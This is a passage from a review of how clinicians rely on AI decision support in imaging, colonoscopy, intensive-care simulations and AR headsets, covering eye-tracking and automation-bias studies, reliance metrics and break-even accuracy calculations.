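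Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the same pattern on chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 images with and without boxes that they believed came from an AI. When a box correctly marked a nodule, they looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image. Their gaze also covered more of the lungs, by 10.5 percentage points, which is the opposite of tunnelling. However, all three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. Practice may have made the second reading quicker and less thorough, and so exaggerated the effect of the boxes.

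The averages also hide a large difference between the readers. Twelve of the X-rays contained a nodule but had no box. One radiologist was right on eight of these when reading unaided but on only two in the session with boxes, while the other two did slightly better in that session. The radiologist who did worse was also the fastest, spending about 5 seconds on a typical image with a correct box, compared with 13 to 15 for the others. Twelve images and three readers are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that average coverage can rise while one reader misses most of the nodules the software left unmarked.

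In colonoscopy, boxes that mark suspected polyps seem to narrow the search. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 short recordings to 21 people, about half of them novices, with and without boxes drawn by the GI Genius software. The software marked polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds, but people took about as long to press a button with the boxes (2.90 seconds) as without them (2.97 seconds). They found 16 of the 17 polyps either way. With the boxes, they mistook normal tissue for a polyp in a median of six recordings, compared with four without them.

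Their eyes also travelled a shorter distance, a median of 233 cm per recording with the boxes and 249 cm without. In recordings that contained no polyp, where people had to keep searching, the distance fell from 369 cm to 330 cm. Troya and colleagues suspect that participants were waiting for a box to appear. Waiting would be efficient if the software found every polyp, but people could overlook any it missed. The study did not test this directly, since people found as many polyps with the boxes as without.

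The search may narrow in video because other tissue passes out of view while the clinician looks at a box. But an eye-tracking study of mammograms, which are still images, also found that readers covered less of the breast with AI support. The effect probably depends on the task and the reader as well as the display.

Attention to boxes may also change over a working day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (2026) analysed 1,700 procedures at a Montreal hospital. It compared the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth), with and without AI. In a doctor's first three procedures of the day, ADR was 49.9% with AI and 39.4% without. In later procedures the rates were about the same, at 39.9% with AI and 40.9% without. Ordinary tiredness should have lowered both rates,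 so the pattern fits the idea that doctors stop responding to repeated alerts. But the study did not measure attention, and differences between the patients seen early and late could have contributed.

Recordings leave out much of the work. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* points out that during a live procedure the doctor has to steer the instrument and search the screen at once. The dataset includes gaze data from live procedures as well as from recordings. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* is a completed, registered study of endoscopists' gaze during live colonoscopy with AI in 52 patients. If workload matters as much as the nephrectomy trial suggests, live results may be worse than results from people watching a video.

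### What carries over from anatomy to AI predictions

Dixon's outlines stayed on the screen and helped people steer, but they did not mark the screw or the displaced nerve as problems. An AI detector marks the abnormality itself, which can protect against the misses seen in the surgical experiments. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two driving studies in which boxes around hazards, such as pedestrians, made drivers less likely to overlook them. Software that recognised a stray screw could do the same for a surgeon.

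The protection extends only to things the software can recognise. A polyp detector will not box a stray screw, and a lung-nodule detector will not box a breast mass. For findings like these, the surgical experiments are a reasonable warning, especially when the clinician is busy and has to act on the overlay. The size of the effect in those experiments does not apply to AI boxes, which come and go and may be wrong, so the clinician has to check them in a way that an anatomical outline might not require. Troya and Matsumoto cannot provide that estimate because neither study planted an unexpected finding of another kind. Dixon's overlay was also shown on a monitor, so its relevance to headsets is an inference too.

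A doctor who misses a polyp during a colonoscopy because no box appeared around it has relied on the software and failed to search independently of it. This is not inattentional blindness in the strict sense, because the doctor expects polyps and is looking for them.

### Displays that leave attention for the rest of the scene

*Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* proposes placing guidance beside the operative view, partly to reduce inattentional blindness, which overlays can cause even when registration is perfect. The experiments with second screens suggest that this would help a little at best, since people still missed most of the surprises.

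Aviation research favours graphics attached to a real object, such as an outline over the runway. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard report that these seem to reduce inattentional blindness, whereas a tunnel drawn in the sky to show the flight path seems to increase it. By analogy, an outline around a visible growth should take up less attention than a planned needle path floating over the skin, though surgeons may not respond as pilots do. *Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality*, a laboratory study from 2019, found that people were better at noticing changes in the scene when only one eye saw the overlay. This would be simple to try in a headset but would remove the depth cue that comes from using both eyes.

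Designers can also reduce the number of interruptions. Troya and colleagues found that people looked at false boxes for less than half the time the boxes were on screen, and least at those lasting under a second. The researchers suggest that developers consider suppressing these brief boxes. However, a delay long enough to filter them out could also suppress the box for a real polyp that is visible only for a moment.

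The most direct evidence that a system can widen attention comes from one that used sound. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a Japanese trial with 400 patients. An eye tracker followed the doctor's gaze during colonoscopy, and a high tone sounded when the doctor looked at the outer parts of the screen and a low one when they did not. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with the tones and 39.2% in the control group, with no significant increase in examination time. The gain came from doctors who had rarely looked at the edges before. The tones did not increase the detection of advanced adenomas, and the doctors knew which patients were in which group. The trial compared the tones with usual colonoscopy, not with AI boxes, so it is not known whether the tones would counteract the narrower search that Troya and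 colleagues measured.

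## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. A radiologist may act on wrong advice, for example by calling a healthy woman back for tests because software marked her mammogram, or may miss a cancer because the software did not mark it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), both kinds of error occur in aviation and similar monitoring work, and there is evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. The size of the effect appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result, so no single figure covers all of medicine.

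### How researchers measure reliance

In the usual experiment, a clinician decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. The researchers know the right answer in each case. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the clinician follows the advice, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right-advice cases in which the clinician rejects it. Researchers need both rates because a clinician who accepts all advice has an under-reliance rate of zero but an over-reliance rate of 100%.

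These rates still include some mistakes that the clinician would have made without any advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of reliance, about half of which use a stricter method. This method counts only the cases in which advice could have changed the result. It measures how many people switched to the right answer among those who were wrong at first and then saw right advice, and how many kept their answer among those who were right at first and then saw wrong advice.

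The choice of denominator matters a great deal, as one experiment with physicians shows. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave each of 46 physicians 16 written multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When they were right and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

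Those 17 cases are 35% of the decisions in which the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, but only 2% of all 736 decisions. The study's figures imply that the model was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians' final answer was wrong in 61 of those (66%), although 44 of the 61 had been wrong from the start. A headline could correctly use any of these three percentages.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI. One kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, an expert corrected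 an earlier error. On average, the AI still made the estimates more accurate. Some of the reversals may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since people estimating by eye rarely give the same number twice.

Numerical estimates allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the true value is 20%, this change moves a correct answer to the wrong side of the 25% threshold. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Time pressure increased the influence of the AI's estimate. Reversals did not become more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

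A trust questionnaire can't replace these counts, because it gives only one general rating of the system. Suppose two radiologists both rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and both accept 90% of the right advice. If one also accepts 90% of the wrong advice and the other accepts 20%, they pose very different risks to patients. Raees and Papangelis add that people can trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

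### Radiologists given deliberately wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in imaging. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The screen showed them a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

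| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestions were right. When they were wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced ones, but still fewer than half. The gap was especially clear when the suggested category was too high. Inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of how far such suggestions shifted their ratings, compared with 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

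These figures are not estimates of what happens in a clinic. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, without an AI, and 30% of those in the main set were wrong. In the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez points out that this is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because the scale has several steps. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted that the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% therefore compares readings with correct and wrong suggestions, and the study can't show how much worse wrong advice was than no advice.

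### What happens when real software misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader assessed 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases at least six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had picked cases that included many AI errors. The software missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 healthy women.

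On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, or roughly 10 cancers found compared with five or six. With AI, the readers also made slightly fewer eye fixations per second on these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47). Less active searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the fixation rate fell by only about 6% while detection fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

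Readers did better with AI on the 14 healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared about three of these women alone and five or six with AI. This result is harder to explain, because readers who simply followed the AI should have called back more of the women. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the team's interpretation that readers reviewed the false marks more quickly and superficially, but this doesn't explain why they were right more often.

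One possible reason is that the software gave each mark a suspicion score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the 10 readers marked a false alarm when reading alone. The AI put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers then marked a false alarm. The study counts this advice as wrong, but the readers may have taken a score of 35 as a sign that the woman was probably healthy.

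Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to call anyone back in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't rule this out. The readers also had little experience with AI, and all the marks came from one company's product. The fall in sensitivity is large enough to take seriously, but ten readers and 14 missed cancers are too few to estimate its size precisely.

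Taib's team concludes that developers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. But software that misses fewer cancers usually makes more marks, and AuntMinnie reports that cases with four or more marks took longer to read (a median of 34 seconds) than cases with none (25 seconds).

AI support can still improve breast screening. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that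 appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI.

The two results are compatible because software in routine use misses a much smaller share of cancers than the 14 in 40 in Taib's test set. If it misses 10%, and readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, overall sensitivity drops by 3.2 points. A gain of about 3.6 points on the other 90% of cancers would offset this. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane compares Taib's study with one published a week later, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. Pesapane attributes the difference to who was reading with the software. The mix of cases probably matters at least as much.

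### Whether clinicians defer more to software than to people

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Radiologists may even be more sceptical of AI than of other radiologists. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The first opinion came from either another radiologist or a commercial AI, and the second reader could accept, remove or add marks. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or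 a machine (19.1%) than when they did not (13.6%).

This extra scrutiny mostly removed false alarms, which fits the results from Taib's readers. Final decisions were still less accurate after an AI opinion (80.8% correct) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms to begin with. The second readers' scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct AI marks. The research team included a researcher from Hera-MI, the software's maker.

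### Doctors who kept believing a wrong classification

In the mammography studies, nobody told the readers whether they had been right. Feedback should help, because doctors who see the AI's predictions fail can stop believing them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using two online experiments with people who reported working as doctors. The task was about treatment, not reading images.

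In the first experiment, 105 doctors saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctors chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict the drug's effect, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

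The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled "high" and 56% of those labelled "low", for whom the AI had predicted little benefit. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the doctors' average was 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. Treating so many of the "high" patients may have contributed to the overestimate, because a doctor who treats 27 of 30 patients sees only three go untreated, which is too few to show what the drug adds.

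The second experiment, with 118 other doctors, used a drug that did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the right rating was zero. The doctors rated the drug 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group. They treated only 37% of the "low" group, which left about 19 untreated patients for comparison, but still concluded the drug worked moderately well. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, so the AI can't have caused all of this error, but the 20-point difference between the groups came from the labels.

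The first experiment also tested whether doctors' opinions about AI predicted their behaviour. The doctors rated the system's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average and completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI, but neither measure predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions. This is direct evidence against using a questionnaire instead of counting decisions, although it comes from one artificial task.

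Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible at first. Doctors learn to follow tested protocols and not to overrule them because of a few patients, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested. This explanation is weaker for the final ratings, in which the doctors judged what the drug had done for patients whose outcomes they had just seen. The experiments also had no group with labels from a human expert. Wrong labels had a similar effect in an earlier version with members of the public, so the problem may be labels in general rather than AI labels in particular.

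Training in AI may not be enough to prevent such errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

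### How accurate the AI has to be

Automation bias does not make an AI harmful overall if the advice is right often enough. Call the clinician's accuracy c when the AI is right, w when it is wrong and u without any AI. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the clinician's average accuracy with it is pc + (1 − p)w. This is higher than u only if

p > (u − w) / (c − w)

In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the AI was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The study did not measure their accuracy without AI, so suppose it was 75%. To match that, the AI would have to be right about 80% of the time, or (75 − 45.5) / (82.3 − 45.5). A more accurate AI would raise the radiologists' average accuracy, and a less accurate one would lower it. The fake AI in the experiment was right on 70% of the main set, which gives the radiologists an average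 accuracy of about 71%, below the assumed 75%.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed value. It is 67% if these radiologists would have been right 70% of the time alone, and 94% if they would have been right 80% of the time. Better clinicians have less to gain from good advice, so they need a more accurate AI. When c is no higher than u, even a perfect AI would not help. Something close to this happened in a trial, reviewed by Sánchez, of 50 physicians working through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected good advice or asked for it poorly, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little.

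The skin-disease experiment provides a measured value of u for checking the formula. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that physicians were right in 89.6% of decisions when the model was right and 33.7% when it was wrong, compared with 70.8% unaided. At these rates, the model must be right more than 66% of the time to improve physicians' accuracy. It was right about 87.5% of the time, so it helped.

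Even this calculation is too simple, because it uses one unaided accuracy for every question. Before seeing any advice, the physicians were right 73% of the time on questions the model got right and 52% on those it got wrong, so the questions that were hard for the model were also harder for them. The wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 52% to 34%, and not by the 37 points found by comparing 34% with their overall unaided accuracy of 70.8%. Using the separate unaided figures lowers the break-even point to about 53%. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the example based on Dratsch's study may also overstate the accuracy needed.

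The formula also gives all errors equal weight, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. It assumes that clinicians behave the same way however accurate the AI is. If they check a more accurate system less carefully, w will fall as p rises, and some of the expected benefit will be lost.

### Whether laboratory results apply to practice

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that most experiments are misleading because they reduce clinical work to accepting or rejecting one AI answer. In practice, clinicians can use part of a recommendation. They may also see the AI's output at a different point in their work, such as after they have placed an order. A wrong diagnosis can even help a patient if it leads the doctor to run another test or arrange an early follow-up, but an experiment that ends when the participant clicks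 on a diagnosis would record only the error.

This objection applies well to treatment advice in intensive care, where doctors can adapt a suggestion and watch the patient's response, and where researchers have begun to run more realistic simulations. It is less convincing when the software leaves a cancer unmarked, because if the radiologist misses it too, nothing prompts another test. Sivaraman's group still recommends measuring reliance, but in settings closer to real work.

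Experiments with high error rates make wrong advice seem more common than it is, so they exaggerate the total harm. But frequent errors may also put participants on guard, so clinicians could be more likely to follow a given wrong result in a hospital than in a laboratory. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update makes it worse.

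A realistic test would use working software with its natural errors, and clinicians who had used it for months. The clinicians would work at normal speed, write ordinary reports, and have access to colleagues and earlier scans. Researchers would randomly assign some cases to clinicians working without AI to measure unaided accuracy. They would then follow patients long enough to find the cancers that both the clinician and the software had missed.

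If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and the software misses 10% of those cancers, such a study would need about 167,000 women to include 100 missed cancers. The size required is the main reason researchers fill experimental test sets with errors.

All the experiments described here also used flat screens, mostly showing still images or text that participants could re-examine. Over-reliance could be greater during a procedure, but measuring this requires experiments in which participants must act on the advice while they work.

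## Trust in AI tested in simulated wards, headsets and virtual reality

Researchers can use a simulated ward to test how doctors act on AI advice while they work. Whereas a reading study usually puts all the information on one screen, here the doctor has to gather it by reading a chart, examining a mannequin and questioning a nurse. Eye tracking shows which of these sources the doctor returns to after seeing the AI's advice. Researchers can also add a deadline or a colleague who disagrees. The drawback is a smaller sample, because every participant has to attend in person.

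### The intensive-care simulation at Imperial College London

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in Imperial's simulation centre of 38 doctors with recent experience of intensive care. The room held a mannequin, a monitor showing its vital signs, a paper chart and a large screen for the AI's advice. A researcher acted as the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers.

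The study tested treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can make blood pressure collapse. After assessing the patient, the doctor chose the next hour's dose of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the doctor chose again. The doctor also said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion and would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

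The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without using a real AI. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe, to establish some trust. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a sharp increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Before starting, the doctors were told that the system had performed well on past patient data but had not yet been evaluated on new patients.

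The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract says that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure is a share of the 76 unsafe trials and includes those in which the doctor would not have stopped the doses but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues argue that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Doctors had asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, so a request does not prove that they had spotted a problem. Requests rose to 57% after unsafe advice, which suggests that some doctors had noticed something wrong.

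The 29% figure for safe advice excludes requests for help, so it should be compared with the 83% figure. Doctors asked for a second opinion in 36% of the trials with safe advice. If such requests are counted, as they are in the 92% figure, doctors stopped or referred between 36% and 65% of the safe recommendations. Stopping safe advice was not necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the ideal doses in sepsis and the doctors' own first choices for the same patient varied widely.

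Some doctors may have refused to let a machine give an extreme dose but still moved their own prescription towards that dose. After seeing the advice, doctors changed their prescription in 46% of all trials. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice, by 40 ml per hour compared with 80 after safe advice. The weight of advice, which allows for how far the AI's dose was from the doctor's own, did not differ clearly between safe and unsafe recommendations. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

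Junior doctors asked for help more often than senior doctors (70% compared with 28%), and the two groups stopped or referred similar shares of the unsafe advice (94% and 91%). The juniors' result therefore depends heavily on access to a senior colleague, who may not be available at night.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted unsafe doses they had intended to stop. A trusted colleague might have more influence than a researcher following a script. Colleagues can also warn a doctor against bad advice, but the experiment did not test that.

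### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. These 19 fixated on the AI screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, an average of 960 times compared with 700 for safe advice. The doctors evidently found the unsafe advice odd, but they did not look more often at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin, so there is no sign that they returned to the patient's data to work out why. The doses were so extreme that what the doctors had already read may have been enough. A subtler error might be impossible to catch without checking the data again.

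Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, examined how the same 19 doctors used explanations. Alongside each recommendation, the screen showed four:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, by the AI's own scoring
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five items of patient data that had counted most
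- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI in training

In theory, a doctor who doubts the advice will study the explanation and find the flaw. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they were unlikely to expose the unsafe dose. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against explanations in general.

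The study is better evidence about the limits of questionnaires. The doctors rated the explanations as useful, at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. Fixation counts can also mislead. The doctors blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's output (23.7 times a minute) as when looking at the patient, chart or monitor (12.0). People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the extra looks at the AI screen may not have involved much careful thought.

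### What a 92% rejection rate means for safety

If 5% of an AI's recommendations are unsafe and doctors stop or refer 92% of those, then 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors accept four of them, or 0.4% of the total. If only the 83% that doctors stop themselves count as caught, they accept eight or nine.

Whether 0.4% is acceptable depends on how often the system gives advice. The simulated system recommended doses for one hour at a time, so a unit with 20 patients on it would receive 480 recommendations a day, and doctors would accept about two unsafe ones. Not all of these would cause harm, since a nurse might notice or the next hour's dose might correct the problem. At the rates in the experiment, doctors would also stop about 275 of the 950 safe recommendations in every 1,000. Nearly nine in ten of the recommendations they stopped would be safe, and much of the benefit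 of a good system could be lost.

The rejection rate for unsafe advice may well be lower in routine use. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, and Nagendran and colleagues chose extreme ones to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. The doctors also had no deadline or other patients waiting, and a researcher was recording their answers. On a real ward, a doctor who has seen hundreds of good recommendations in a row has less reason to examine the next one closely.

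An experiment with heart sounds shows how easily doctors can miss that an AI system is getting worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, using a laptop and headphones. The instructions put the AI's accuracy at 96%, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them also judged each recording before seeing the AI's advice, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so harder recordings do not explain the drop.

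The 48 participants still overrode more than half of the AI's answers in the last block, where every answer was wrong. But only six mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and a real fault might be less severe or intermittent. Even so, doctors who reject individual errors may not realise that the system has failed and that they should report it.

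Doctors can also do much better than the advice they receive. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult sepsis decisions in which the AI was often wrong. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the AI. The experiment did not use a simulated ward, so resistance to bad sepsis advice is not limited to the Imperial set-up.

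### Wrong diagnoses in simulated consultations

An extreme dose is easier to recognise than a plausible but wrong diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested plausible but wrong diagnoses with 13 Spanish family doctors. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations from their home computers with a language model that played the patient. In a randomly chosen set of consultations, a second AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctor then submitted up to three diagnoses.

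After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% of those without it. Consultations with the AI took about 11% longer. The researchers had selected difficult cases and told the doctors not to look anything up, so the benefit could be smaller in real practice.

The AI also produced suggestions in consultations where the doctor could not see them, which shows how often doctors reach the same wrong answer on their own. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 38.8% of the time if it was hidden and 55.8% if it was visible. The 17-point difference estimates over-reliance, but it could be due to chance.

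These doctors agreed with wrong diagnoses far more often than the Imperial doctors accepted unsafe doses. The tasks and participants differ, so the gap has no single explanation, but the gap is a reason not to apply the 92% figure to diagnostic AI. One of the three researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Reliance on AI suggestions in an AR headset

The closest test of reliance inside a headset involved coffee machines. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, a study first released in 2025, recruited 32 people aged 18 to 28 from a university community. Wearing an Apple Vision Pro, they stood in a two-storey building and had 20 seconds to choose which of four machines would give them coffee soonest. The time for each machine was

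time = walking distance / walking speed + 15 seconds × number of people waiting

At the set speed of 1 metre per second, a machine 40 metres away with one person waiting takes 55 seconds, and one 20 metres away with three people waiting takes 65.

The headset showed this information in two ways. The X-ray view drew a life-size model of the building over the real one, so participants could see the machines and virtual queues through the walls. The minimap was a flat plan of each floor. In half the trials, a simulated AI also highlighted one machine. In each set of eight such trials, it picked the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst one once. The researchers describe this as 75% accuracy because they counted a middling choice as half correct.

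Participants accepted an average of 1.41 of the three poor suggestions with the X-ray view and 0.72 with the minimap, or about half compared with a quarter. With the X-ray view, they also rejected the AI's choice for a worse one more often, in an average of 1.63 of eight trials compared with 0.84. Greater trust in the AI would not explain the X-ray view's association with both kinds of mistake. The researchers had expected the X-ray view to help people judge the advice, because they would not have to translate a map into the space around them.

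A likelier cause is that participants found the X-ray view harder to read. Even without the AI, their median score was 0.66 out of 1 with the X-ray view and 0.88 with the minimap. Some participants could not count the virtual people because the figures overlapped, and machines just behind a wall looked close even when the walking route was long. With the minimap, 22 of the 32 usually made their own choice before consulting the AI, whereas with the X-ray view people often started from the AI's suggestion. Greater trust may also have contributed, since a few said that the realistic display made the advice more convincing. Confidence was about the same with both displays.

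One clear advantage of the X-ray view was that participants almost always pointed correctly to the machine they had chosen. They made more errors with the minimap. An overlay on the body might similarly help surgeons reach a target they have already chosen and checked.

The results apply to clinicians only loosely. Surgeons know the anatomy, have other scans to consult and bear responsibility for a patient, while these participants earned 20 cents for each best choice. Expertise should make bad suggestions easier to spot, but wrong mammogram suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The perceptual difficulty is more likely to apply to surgeons, because depth is also hard to judge in surgical overlays, and a surgeon who cannot easily check a suggestion may be more inclined to accept it. The experiment compared two displays in the same headset, so it cannot show whether a headset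 increases reliance compared with a monitor.

### Clinicians using headsets and smart glasses in 2026

Recent studies with clinicians have mostly tested whether the devices are usable. In *Utility of Augmented Reality Glasses With Waveguide Optics and Facial Recognition Technology*, 14 urologists wore glasses that used AI to recognise mock patients and display their details on a lens. Twelve believed that the glasses improved patient safety. The trial did not test what the urologists would do if the glasses showed the wrong patient's record, which is the error that would matter most. The AI identified patients but did not diagnose disease.

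For *Code Black* (2026), healthcare workers helped design headset displays for emergency teams, including timers and dose checks. They worked on a shared desktop screen, and the researchers treat the results as design ideas rather than evidence that the displays work.

Surgeons have tried live AI overlays in real operations, but there is still little evidence on trust. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* covers six endoscopic operations on the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain, in which AI outlined anatomy. Participants gave it a median trust score of 4.3 out of 7, and the researchers detected no distraction to the surgeon. Some participants criticized its accuracy at the carotid arteries, where a mistake could be fatal. The study did not compare the system with another display or count how often surgeons followed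 a wrong outline.

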